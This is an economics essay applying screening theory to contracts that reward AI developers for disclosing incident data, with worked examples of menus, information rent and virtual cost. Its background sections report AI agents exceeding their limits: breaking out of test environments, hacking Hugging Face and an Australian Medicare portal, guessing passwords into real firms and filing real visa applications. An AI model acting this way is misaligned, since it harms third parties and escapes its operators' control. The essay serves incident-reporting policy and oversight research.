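# Menus of reward-for-disclosure contracts for AI incident data: what screening theory predicts

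## What incident data are, who must report them and why developers hold back

A menu of reward-for-disclosure contracts is a list of offers that a regulator makes to every AI developer. Each offer pairs an amount of information about the developer's failures with a reward for disclosing it, and each developer picks the offer it prefers. The idea comes from screening theory, a branch of economics that developed in the 1970s through work on insurance, taxation and monopoly pricing. The theory studies how one side can design contracts when the other side has information it lacks. When an AI system fails, its developer knows what went wrong and what it stands to lose by disclosing it. A regulator, or a body that pools reports from several developers, usually knows neither.

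The gap became obvious in 2026. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, some of them escaped their test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. Disclosures about models from Anthropic, Meta and Google followed. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, the public learned of such incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the firms their agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements.

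### Incidents, near misses and full reports

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or broke through limits that people had set for it. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not. Official definitions draw the lines in different places. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, takes in cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harms from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for advanced AI.)

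In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) introduced a narrower term, "control incident", in voluntary guidance for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents (AI systems that pursue a goal by taking actions themselves). The guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), defines a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures their operator imposed, whether to define the task or to preserve human oversight. An event can count even if it harms nobody outside the developer. If an attacker provoked the action, for instance by planting instructions in text that the agent reads, the agencies treat it as instructed and exclude it. A control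 near miss is an occurrence that did not become a control incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The agencies define a control incident by its source, an AI system, and a cybersecurity incident by its target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, but a control incident need not involve hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that didn't. Anthropic had told a model to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself.

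Near misses are worth including in incident data because they reveal weaknesses that have not yet hurt anyone. Hoefer argues that a run of near misses can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. For much the same reason, aviation authorities have collected reports of close calls for decades.

The amount of detail a developer discloses about an event varies widely. California's reporting form has only four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that follows the much more extensive October guidance keeps tamper-resistant logs of what its agents did and preserves other evidence, then uses these to reconstruct the sequence of events, find the root cause and write an after-action report. A short notice lets an authority count the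 event and perhaps warn a victim, but another developer needs the root-cause analysis to learn which of its own safeguards would have failed in the same way.

Disclosure depth, written as q in the algebra of screening, ranges from a short notice to full logs and root-cause analysis. In the best-known example of fairly deep disclosure, the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI published a technical report and let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate. Even so, GovAI judged that the limited scope of the voluntary investigations into recent incidents left important questions unanswered.

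### The reporting rules at the end of 2026

The main American law is *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), or SB 53, which applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) compares it with the New York, Illinois and European Union rules. The Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) covers the general rules of US securities law that can also apply.

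| Rule | Deadline | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | A "critical safety incident" |
| New York RAISE Act (from the start of 2027) | 72 hours | Essentially California's definition |
| Illinois SB 315 (from the start of 2027) | 72 hours | Essentially California's definition |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Without undue delay | A "serious incident" involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models |
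| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule for public companies | Four business days | A cybersecurity incident that the company determines to be material to investors |

The deadlines are tight, but the triggers are narrow. Under SB 53 a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what the model does), or their alteration or theft, with death or bodily injury as a result;
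- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means that a single incident contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

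The breakouts of 2026 mostly consisted of models entering other people's computer systems during training or testing, and reading or copying what they found. They killed or injured nobody, and most exposed no personal data. That rules out every item on the list except deception, and a model that breaks into a third party's server while looking for an answer has not obviously deceived its developer, let alone shown a heightened risk of catastrophe. California officials said the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold for mandatory reporting. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake. Fischer and Presta found at the end of November that no breakout had clearly met the threshold in any of the three state laws.

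European law is less settled, and a developer reading it in good faith could conclude either that the Hugging Face hack was reportable or that it was not. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one involving death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. Fischer and Presta think this definition arguably leaves out the hack. Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the hack was reportable, though future incidents may not be. The European Commission has stated that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which found the notification insufficient and began an inquiry.

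No US federal law clearly requires developers to report breakouts. State data-breach laws apply when certain types of personal information leak, so they don't cover a breakout in which a model retrieves only aggregate statistics. In October 2026, a White House task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA also includes notifying the government among its ten voluntary practices.

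Two policy reports from the autumn of 2026 respond to these gaps. GovAI recommends that mandatory regimes cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious events, rules on what data developers must preserve, more reliable ways of tracing an agent to its developer, and follow-up to ensure that developers fix what failed. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) examine how California should implement SB 53. They describe the law as a response to an evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching bad policy but waiting leaves society exposed. The law relies on companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, because they hold much of the expertise, and gives public bodies the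 power to verify their claims. This approach is of little use if incident reports are few and thin, and the report adds that California still needs to ensure that the government receives sufficient information on serious incidents.

### Two late disclosures

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian eastern time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked an experimental, internal-only model, running without the full safeguards of its public products, to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions. The model had trouble finding the figures, then found a way to gain non-public access to the portal and used it.

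Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates that followed, taken from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email.

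The first notice came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI had known about the breach for at least 29 of those days. A 15-day limit like California's would have expired on 27 August, and a 72-hour limit on 15 August. OpenAI later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

The email was also less complete than it looked. In it, OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of the model accessing credentials. By the end of September the company's account had changed. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) includes credentials among the things the model retrieved. An honest early notice can turn out to be wrong, and SB 53 lets developers correct one by filing an amended report, but an agency deciding which passwords to change would have wanted the later version.

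Google's case was different. In May 2026 its Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a test run by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates AI models. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini was supposed to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company, which happened to share its name with a real one, and that the test environment had internet access by accident. The model guessed passwords to get into one company's systems and found credentials for the other two in a public repository. It stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Irregular notified the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, nearly two months later, and only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. Google said it had contacted the affected businesses, so the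 delay was in informing the public.

It is debatable whether the Gemini break-ins were control incidents, because Google's model had instructions to break into something and applied them to the wrong target. Under every law in the table, the developer makes the first classification, so it has to settle such questions itself before it knows whether it has anything to report.

The two cases also show why it matters when a reporting deadline starts. A deadline that starts at discovery, as California's does, does not reward a developer for looking harder for incidents. Under California's rule, the 54 days before OpenAI documented the Medicare breach would not count against the company. Anthropic had a similar gap after one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October. It reported fairly quickly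 once it knew, but the police still complained of a delay of roughly two months.

### What disclosure costs a developer

The private compliance cost of disclosure consists mainly of staff time, legal exposure, damage to reputation and lost secrets. It includes only what disclosure itself adds. If a victim would have found the intruder and sued anyway, the lawsuit is a cost of the incident rather than of reporting it.

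Reporting an incident takes staff time. Developers first have to find it in their records, and OpenAI's retrospective review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Someone then has to reconstruct what the agent did and check which outside systems it touched, and a root-cause analysis takes researchers away from building models. A four-item form might take an afternoon, but a full report could occupy a team for weeks.

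Legal exposure is probably a stronger reason to hold back. A candid report records what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value those facts as much as a safety researcher would. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over a series of incidents involving its models, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the Hugging Face hack, as CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. Fischer and Presta, however, argue that companies are mostly not responsible when their agents hack, since the federal computer-crime statute requires proof of intentional unauthorised access. Until courts rule, two general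 counsels with the same facts could judge the legal risk of reporting them very differently.

Concern for reputation can encourage or discourage disclosure. OpenAI apologised for the breaches and for its response to them in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then had to answer to Australian lawmakers on 6 October. OpenAI conceded that day that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Much of the embarrassment came from the delay. A developer that expects an incident to become public anyway may protect its reputation by reporting early, while one that expects it to stay secret has a lot to lose by reporting it. The reputational harm from disclosure therefore depends on the developer's private estimate of the chance that someone else will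 find out.

The last reason developers hold back is to protect trade secrets. Even OpenAI's brief public explanation of the Medicare breach revealed that it trains models on tasks drawn from a broad collection of research questions. Full logs would reveal far more about how a developer builds and tests its systems. To reduce this risk, lawmakers exempted incident reports from California's public records law in SB 53, and state agencies must be mindful of trade secrets when they pass reports on. Still, Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate" state agencies as possible recipients, and a developer has to trust all of them with its secrets.

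These burdens differ between companies. A developer that keeps orderly logs can reconstruct an incident with less work, and one that faces a lawsuit has more to fear from candour. If a developer's training method is unusual, its logs are more valuable to rivals. Irregular's tests come close to a natural comparison of how companies disclose. The vendor confirmed that the breaches at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were all part of one issue and that it had told the relevant developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) documents that the four companies still disclosed separately over seven weeks, with Google last.

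The evidence does not support ranking the four companies' disclosure costs by those dates. Google may have faced a high cost of disclosure, regarded a vendor's misconfigured test as too minor to announce, or simply moved slowly. The facts that would settle the matter are in internal logs and legal advice, so a regulator would need much of the disclosure before it could estimate what the disclosure cost. Asking the company does not help much either, because every developer has a reason to claim a high cost if the regulator plans to compensate developers for their costs or to excuse those with high costs from detailed reporting.

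### Types, menus and information rent

In screening theory, a party's type, often written θ, is the hidden trait that drives its behaviour. With incident data, that trait is the developer's cost of disclosure. The simplest case has two developers, and disclosure to any given depth costs the high-cost developer twice as much as the low-cost one. Each developer knows its own type. The regulator knows that both types exist but cannot tell which developer is which.

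A contract here is a depth of disclosure together with a reward. The reward might be money or something else the developer values, such as lighter treatment for the reported incident. A menu is a set of contracts open to every developer. Screening means learning a party's type from the contract it picks. Car insurers do this when they offer a cheap policy with a large excess (the part of any claim that the driver pays) and a more expensive policy with a small one. Drivers who know they are careful tend to choose the large excess, so their choice gives the insurer information that a questionnaire could not reliably obtain.

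A carelessly designed menu fails because a developer can choose the contract meant for another. Suppose the regulator designs a short-notice contract for the high-cost developer and a full-report contract for the low-cost developer, and sets each reward equal to the intended developer's cost. The low-cost developer would make no profit on the full report, but the reward for a short notice is twice its cost of filing one, so it files the short notice. The regulator receives two short notices, overpays for one of them, and doesn't learn which developer could have supplied the logs cheaply.

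To fix the menu, the regulator must make the full-report contract at least as attractive to the low-cost developer as the short notice. This requirement is called incentive compatibility, and it means that each type does best with the contract the regulator designed for it. The high-cost developer must therefore not prefer the full report. In this example it doesn't, because the improved reward is still less than its doubled cost. The menu must also satisfy the participation constraint, which means that each type does at least as well by joining as by staying out.

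The repair costs money because the low-cost developer now receives its full cost plus what it could have gained by posing as a high-cost developer. The amount above cost is its information rent, which the regulator pays only because it cannot observe the developer's costs.

Existing laws use a uniform mandate, which leaves developers no rent because it pays them nothing. It requires the same disclosure from every covered developer and penalizes refusal, by up to $1 million per violation in California. Developers cannot opt out, at least on paper, and taxpayers do not reward companies for admitting their own failures, which many people would find perverse. But a mandate sets one depth of reporting for everyone. If lawmakers require only four short items, they forgo the root-cause analysis that a low-cost developer might have supplied for a modest reward. If they demand full logs, a high-cost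 developer bears a heavy burden and has a strong motive not to classify events as incidents. How much a menu would improve on a mandate therefore depends largely on how much developers' costs differ. If the costs are similar, a single well-chosen depth loses little. The staggered announcements after Irregular's tests hint at real differences, but nobody outside the companies has measured them.

None of the AI reporting regimes described above offers a menu. California, New York, Illinois and the EU each impose a single duty on the developers and events they cover. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving less powerful models, and the federal guidance invites deeper disclosure, but neither offers a graded reward for voluntary disclosure. The closest thing to a menu is GovAI's proposal to pilot safe harbour arrangements, under which a developer that reports candidly and early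 would face a smaller penalty or none.

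## How a menu separates low-cost from high-cost developers

A regulator offering a graded menu would have to decide how much to reward each depth of disclosure. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, solved a very similar problem for regulators that must set a monopolist's prices without knowing its costs. They derived the best prices and subsidies, based on the cost the firm reports, that would never leave the firm with a loss or let it gain by lying. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) treats AI regulation as the same kind of problem, because AI providers keep information about their data, models and training to themselves, while the regulator has to prove that they broke the rules. Baron and Myerson's reasoning applies to incident data if depth of disclosure takes the place of the monopolist's output.

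### The running example

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that disclosure of depth q is worth 10q to the regulator, which pays a reward t for it and so ends up with 10q − t. Disclosure costs the developer θq²/2, so each further layer of logs and analysis costs more than the one before. The low-cost developer has θ = 1 and the high-cost developer has θ = 2. The regulator thinks the two types are equally likely and gives no weight to developers' profit. Suppose also, and this is a strong assumption, that the regulator can verify depth perfectly, so a developer cannot collect the reward for full logs and hand over half of them.

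If the regulator knew a developer's θ, it would buy depth until the cost of the next unit, θq, equaled its value. It would choose q = 10 for the low-cost developer and q = 5 for the high-cost one, and pay each exactly its cost, 50 and 25. After payment, the regulator would gain 50 from the low-cost developer and 25 from the high-cost one, an average of 37.5.

Once the regulator cannot observe θ, the low-cost developer takes the shallow contract, which pays it 25 for a disclosure that costs it 12.5. The regulator's average payoff drops to 25.

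### Four constraints, two of which bind

Write q₁ and t₁ for the depth and reward meant for the low-cost developer, and q₂ and t₂ for those meant for the high-cost developer. The menu has to satisfy four conditions:

- incentive compatibility for the low-cost developer: t₁ − q₁²/2 ≥ t₂ − q₂²/2
- incentive compatibility for the high-cost developer: t₂ − q₂² ≥ t₁ − q₁²
- participation of the low-cost developer: t₁ − q₁²/2 ≥ 0
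- participation of the high-cost developer: t₂ − q₂² ≥ 0

Only two of these limit what the regulator can do. Armstrong and Sappington's *Toward a Synthesis of Models of Regulatory Policy Design with Limited Information* sets out the argument for a monopolist with two possible cost levels, and it applies here with little change.

If the high-cost developer breaks even, the low-cost developer will also participate, because it can take the same contract and deliver the same depth at half the cost. The high-cost developer's participation constraint must hold with equality, so t₂ = q₂². If that developer made a profit, the regulator could save money by cutting both rewards by that amount, and neither developer would switch contracts or leave.

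The low-cost developer's incentive constraint must also hold with equality. If the developer strictly preferred its own contract, the regulator could lower t₁ until the developer was indifferent between the two contracts. This gives t₁ = q₁²/2 + q₂²/2. The first term is the low-cost developer's cost and the second is its information rent.

The high-cost developer's incentive constraint is slack because of a property called single crossing. The marginal cost of depth, θq, is higher for the high-cost developer at every depth. At depth 5, one more unit costs the low-cost developer about 5 and the high-cost developer about 10, so an extra reward of 7 would persuade only the low-cost developer. A reward increase that only just compensates the low-cost developer for going deeper is therefore too small to tempt the high-cost one. (The property is called single crossing because, if each type's equally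 profitable combinations of depth and reward are drawn as a curve, a curve for one type crosses a curve for the other only once.) Adding the two incentive constraints together also gives q₁ ≥ q₂, so no menu can get the high-cost developer to choose a deeper disclosure than the low-cost developer.

### Why only the high-cost developer's depth is cut

With the rewards settled, the regulator only has to choose the depths. Its average payoff is

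½(10q₁ − q₁²/2 − q₂²/2) + ½(10q₂ − q₂²).

No other type of developer would choose the low-cost developer's contract, so the depth it requires, q₁, doesn't affect any developer's rent. The regulator therefore sets q₁ at 10, as it would if it knew the developer's cost.

Raising the shallow contract's depth, q₂, by one unit brings the regulator 10 − 2q₂ from the high-cost developer, but it also raises the low-cost developer's rent by q₂. At a depth of 5, which the regulator would choose if it knew the developer's cost was high, the gain from the last unit is zero and the added rent is 5, so the regulator saves money by reducing the depth. It reduces q₂ until the gain equals the added rent, 10 − 2q₂ = q₂, which gives q₂ = 3.33. The high-cost developer then receives 11.11, exactly its cost. The low-cost developer receives 55.56 for a disclosure that costs it 50, leaving a rent of 5.56. It would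 be no better off with the shallow contract, where it would receive 11.11 and spend 5.56. The high-cost developer would lose 44.44 on the deep contract.

| Arrangement | Low-cost developer (q, t) | High-cost developer (q, t) | Low-cost developer's profit | Regulator's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator knows costs | 10, 50 | 5, 25 | 0 | 37.5 |
| Same two contracts, costs hidden | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
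| Depths of 10 and 5, with t₁ raised to separate the types | 10, 62.5 | 5, 25 | 12.5 | 31.25 |
| Best menu | 10, 55.56 | 3.33, 11.11 | 5.56 | 33.33 |
| Best single contract | 5, 25 | 5, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |

With a single contract for everyone, the regulator can get at most 25 on average. It can do this either by setting the reward high enough for the high-cost developer to join, in which case depth 5 is best, or by offering 50 for depth 10, which only the low-cost developer will accept. If the regulator knew each developer's costs, it would get 37.5. The menu recovers two thirds of the gap between 25 and 37.5, which leaves a shortfall of 4.17. Of that, 2.78 goes to the low-cost developer as rent (5.56, paid half the time), and 1.39 is the value of disclosure that the regulator gives up to keep the rent down.

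The more common low-cost developers are, the more the regulator cuts the high-cost developer's depth. If nine developers in ten had low costs, the regulator would reduce that depth to 0.91, because a generous shallow contract would overpay nine developers for the sake of one. If only one in ten had low costs, the depth would be 4.74, close to the 5 the regulator would choose if it knew each developer's costs.

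The cut is especially awkward for incident reporting because a developer facing a lawsuit over a serious breakout is likely to be a high-cost developer, and its logs may be the ones that other laboratories most need to see. The example assumes that a unit of depth is worth the same whoever supplies it. If the high-cost developer's disclosures were worth 15 per unit instead of 10, the regulator would buy more depth from it, 5 units, but still less than the 7.5 it would buy if it knew the developer's cost.

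### When the regulator leaves high-cost developers out

In the example so far, every developer joins because the first small amount of disclosure costs almost nothing. Joining a real scheme would cost something before a developer disclosed anything. It might have to install a logging system, authorize staff to handle reports and pay lawyers to read the contract. We call this cost k and assume it is the same for every developer.

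Each reward now has to rise by k. If both types join, the depths and the rent stay the same, and the regulator's payoff is 33.33 − k. The regulator could instead offer only the contract with depth 10, for a reward of 50 + k. The high-cost developer would then stay out, and the average payoff would be (50 − k)/2. Leaving high-cost developers out is better for the regulator once k exceeds 16.67.

Some of that exclusion is wasteful. With k = 20, a disclosure of depth 5 from the high-cost developer would be worth 50 and cost a total of 45, so a regulator that knew the developer's cost would buy it. A regulator that doesn't know the cost forgoes the disclosure, because keeping a shallow contract on the menu means paying rent to every low-cost developer. Between k = 16.67 and k = 25, the high-cost developer is excluded only because the regulator can't observe its cost. A voluntary scheme with high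 joining costs could therefore lose the developers that find disclosure hardest, and the regulator would learn nothing from them beyond what the law already requires. Lowering the cost of joining would increase coverage more than raising the rewards for depth.

The standard results also depend on one developer having lower costs at every depth. Armstrong and Sappington examine what happens when a firm with low marginal costs has high fixed costs, and these results can change completely. Suppose the developer with θ = 1 keeps excellent logs but faces more litigation, which adds a fixed cost of 20 if it reports at all. The regulator can offer 70 for depth 10 and 25 for depth 5. The developer with θ = 1 breaks even on the deep contract and would lose 7.5 on the shallow one. The developer with θ = 2 breaks even on the shallow contract and would lose 30 on the deep one. Neither developer earns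 any rent, and the regulator doesn't have to cut either depth. In this example, this works for any extra fixed cost between 12.5 and 50.

Orderly records and legal exposure may be correlated, since large developers are likely to have more of both. A regulator would want to know whether they are before accepting either the rent or the shallow reports as unavoidable.

### Many types and virtual cost

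Real developers won't fall neatly into two groups, so let θ take any value from 1 to 2, with all values equally likely. A developer can now pose as one whose costs are only slightly higher, and the regulator has to make that unprofitable at every θ.

To get a little more depth from developers at some θ, the regulator must compensate them for their own marginal cost, θq. It must also raise the rents of all developers with a lower θ, who would otherwise switch to the more generous contract. A share θ − 1 of developers lies below θ, so the total marginal cost is θq + (θ − 1)q, or (2θ − 1)q. The factor 2θ − 1 is the developer's virtual cost, meaning its true cost plus an allowance for the rent that its contract forces the regulator to pay to others. For other distributions, the virtual cost is θ + F(θ)/f(θ), where F(θ) is the share of developers with costs below θ and f(θ) is the density of developers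 at θ.

The regulator uses the virtual cost in place of the true cost and sets 10 = (2θ − 1)q, which gives q = 10/(2θ − 1). The lowest-cost developer (θ = 1) again discloses to depth 10, because its virtual cost equals its true cost. A developer in the middle (θ = 1.5) discloses to depth 5 instead of 6.67, and the highest-cost developer (θ = 2) discloses to depth 3.33. Their profits are 16.67, 4.17 and zero, respectively.

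The regulator's average payoff from the menu is the average of 50/(2θ − 1), which is 25 × ln 3, or 27.47. If the regulator knew every developer's cost, it would get 34.66. The best single contract still pays developers 25 for depth 5 and gives the regulator a payoff of 25.

The menu is worth only 2.47 more than one contract for everyone, a gain of about 10 per cent, compared with a third when there were two types. With only two types, a low-cost developer that misstates its cost has to take a very shallow contract. With a contract for every type, it can misstate its cost slightly and lose hardly any reward, so the regulator has to pay far more rent to keep it honest. The cost of drafting a menu, explaining it and defending it in court might easily cancel the gain.

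The menu's gain over a single contract grows with the spread of costs. If θ ranged evenly from 1 to 5, a single contract would yield 10 and the best menu 13.73, or 37 per cent more. A regulator therefore needs at least a rough idea of whether the most reluctant developers face two or five times the costs of the least reluctant before it builds an elaborate menu.

### Honest reports and reward schedules

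The revelation principle implies that no questionnaire, auction or negotiation can serve the regulator better than a menu in which each type of developer willingly picks the contract meant for it. Suppose the regulator used one of these procedures, and each type responded in whatever way served it best. The regulator could instead ask each developer for its type, work out what that type would have done under the procedure, and assign it the resulting depth and reward. A developer that lied would get what it could have had by acting like another type, which it had already chosen not to do. It therefore gains nothing by lying, and a menu of these contracts produces the same outcome as the original procedure. The principle can fail when reports are only partly verifiable.

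In practice, nobody has to report a type at all. Bergemann, Heumann and Morris (2025), in *Procurement without Priors*, rely on a companion result, the taxation principle, by which any such menu is equivalent to a single payment rule that fixes a reward for each quantity supplied. In the two-type example, the rule would be 11.11 for disclosure of depth 3.33 or more, 55.56 for depth 10, and nothing for anything shallower than 3.33. With θ spread evenly between 1 and 2, the regulator could publish one formula:

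t = q²/4 + 5q − 8.33

Each developer would then choose for itself the depth that the menu assigned to its type. This schedule pays 5 + q/2 for one more unit of depth. At depth 10, the payment equals the full 10 that the unit is worth to the regulator, so the lowest-cost developer's incentive is not reduced. At depth 3.33, the payment is only 6.67, which leads higher-cost developers to choose less depth than they would if paid the full 10.

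A published schedule has an advantage over a menu labelled by type because no developer has to declare itself a high-cost discloser, from which a plaintiff might draw damaging conclusions. However, anyone who knows the formula can still infer a developer's type from the depth of disclosure it chooses.

### When profit counts or public money is costly

The example takes the extreme position of giving developers' profit no weight, so all rent counts as a loss. In Baron and Myerson's model, the regulator's objective is a weighted sum of the gains to consumers and the firm. Suppose the regulator values each unit of developers' profit at α, between 0 and 1. In the two-type example, the high-cost developer's depth becomes 10/(3 − α), which is 3.33 when α is 0, 4 when α is 0.5, and 5 when α is 1. When α is 1, the regulator doesn't mind paying rent, so it has no reason to cut anyone's depth. The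 low-cost developer's depth is 10 for every value of α.

Laffont and Tirole (1986), in *Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, reached a similar result in a different way. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, explain that in this approach the regulator counts profit in full, but raising public money does harm because taxes discourage useful activity. If each unit of reward costs society 1 + λ, rent is undesirable even to a regulator that fully values the developer's profit. They cite a suggestion that λ is about 0.3 in developed countries and well above 1 in less developed ones.

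With λ = 0.3, the regulator in the example buys less disclosure from every developer, choosing depths of 7.69 and 3.85 even when it knows their costs. Hidden costs leave the low-cost developer's depth at 7.69 and reduce the high-cost developer's from 3.85 to 3.45. The original example shows the same pattern but a much larger cut, from 5 to 3.33. Which approach fits depends on who pays. λ matters a great deal if the treasury funds the scheme. It matters much less for a pooled-incident body funded by its members' fees, and those members may well count one another's profits as benefits.

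### How much a two-item menu captures

An optimal menu with a contract for every type would be hard to administer. The best-known evidence that a regulator can use a simpler menu comes from Laffont and Tirole's model. In that model, unlike in the running example, the regulator sees what the firm spent but can't tell whether high spending reflects bad luck or a lack of effort to economise.

Georgiadis works through a two-type version in the lecture notes *Module 3*. A firm's cost is θ − e, where e is effort, and effort costs the firm e²/2. A regulator that knew θ would want e = 1 from both types. When the regulator doesn't know θ, the best menu still gets e = 1 from the efficient firm, which earns a rent, but gets less effort from the inefficient one. If the types are equally likely and their values of θ differ by 0.5, the inefficient firm's effort falls to 0.5. The disclosure example follows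 the same pattern, with depth reduced instead of effort.

Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, analyzed a menu of only two contracts in this model. Efficient firms choose a fixed price, which lets them keep whatever they save, and inefficient firms choose full reimbursement of their costs. If firms' costs are uniformly distributed and the cost of effort is quadratic, this pair secures at least three quarters of the gain from the best possible menu.

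The result holds less well when high costs are common. In *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, Chu and Sappington (2007) consider distributions in which either low or high costs are more likely. When low costs are likely, Rogerson's pair often captures more than three quarters of the possible gain. But in one of their cases, where costs range widely and high ones are much more likely, it captures less than 20 per cent. They replace the fixed price with a contract that pays a lump sum plus a set fraction of the firm's costs. The new pair captures over 80 per cent in the same case and at least 73 per cent in every setting they consider. Their simulations with bell-shaped cost distributions show a similar pattern.

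Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, shows that Rogerson's menu keeps the buyer's worst-case expected payment as low as possible when the buyer is unsure how costly effort is to the supplier.

For incident data, the natural equivalent would be a choice between a flat fee for a root-cause analysis and a refund of the audited hours spent on it. The refund would cover staff time but not the risk of a lawsuit or of losing secrets, so Rogerson's three-quarters result does not automatically carry over. In the running example, with θ spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best menu of two contracts pays 42.26 for depth 7.32 and 17.86 for depth 4.23. Developers with θ below about 1.37 choose the deeper one. The regulator's average payoff is 26.79, which is 73 per cent of the way from the single contract's 25 to the full menu's 27.47. Further contracts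 could therefore add little, and even a single contract delivers most of the attainable payoff. Menus have been used in other industries. According to Oxera, an economics consultancy, the British energy and water regulators Ofgem and Ofwat have used them to obtain robust spending forecasts from companies.

All these calculations assume that the regulator knows how costs are distributed, which it does not for AI incidents. Bergemann and colleagues show that a buyer who knows only the value of what it is buying should pay the supplier a constant share of that value, whatever the quantity. This guarantees the buyer a fixed fraction of the surplus that would be available with full information, and no scheme can guarantee more. The fraction falls from nearly all of the surplus to 1/e, about 37 per cent, as the buyer's demand becomes more sensitive to price. The running example is at the low end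 because every unit of depth is worth the same amount, 10.

Suppose the regulator pays half the value, a flat 5 per unit of depth. A developer then chooses depth 5/θ, and the regulator keeps half of what it would have had if it knew the developer's cost. That averages 18.75 in the two-type example. The best single contract yields 25, but to set it the regulator has to know the highest cost any developer will have. If it set the reward for θ = 2 and the high-cost developers turned out to have θ = 2.5, they would all stay out, whereas under the flat rate they would still disclose to depth 2. That makes a flat rate a good candidate for a first scheme in an industry with no cost data.

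### Menus of hypothesis tests

In the running example, the regulator pays to learn developers' costs. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) studies a setting where a regulator can sometimes learn the hidden type while giving up almost nothing. This regulator approves or rejects proposals, such as new drugs, based on a statistical test. Each applicant has a private estimate of the chance that its proposal doesn't work. The regulator would like to apply a strict test to doubtful proposals and a more lenient one to promising ones, but it cannot tell which are which.

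Each contract on the menu sets a fee that the applicant pays to enter, a reward it receives if the regulator approves, and a threshold that the evidence must meet. A menu is "separating" if it meets the incentive and participation constraints for every type of applicant. Shi and colleagues characterise every separating menu and prove that such a menu lets the regulator match the error rates it could achieve if it knew each applicant's private estimate.

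Shi and colleagues also measure the cost of this in two ways. Information rent is measured against a regulator that knows every applicant's type. The screening cost is measured against a single contract for everyone, and it is how much more applicants earn from the menu than they would if all of them took the contract meant for the least promising type. They show that the regulator can make the screening cost as small as it likes. Promising applicants gain mainly from the lenient threshold, which raises their chance of approval. The regulator wants to approve good proposals anyway, so that gain doesn't come out of its budget.

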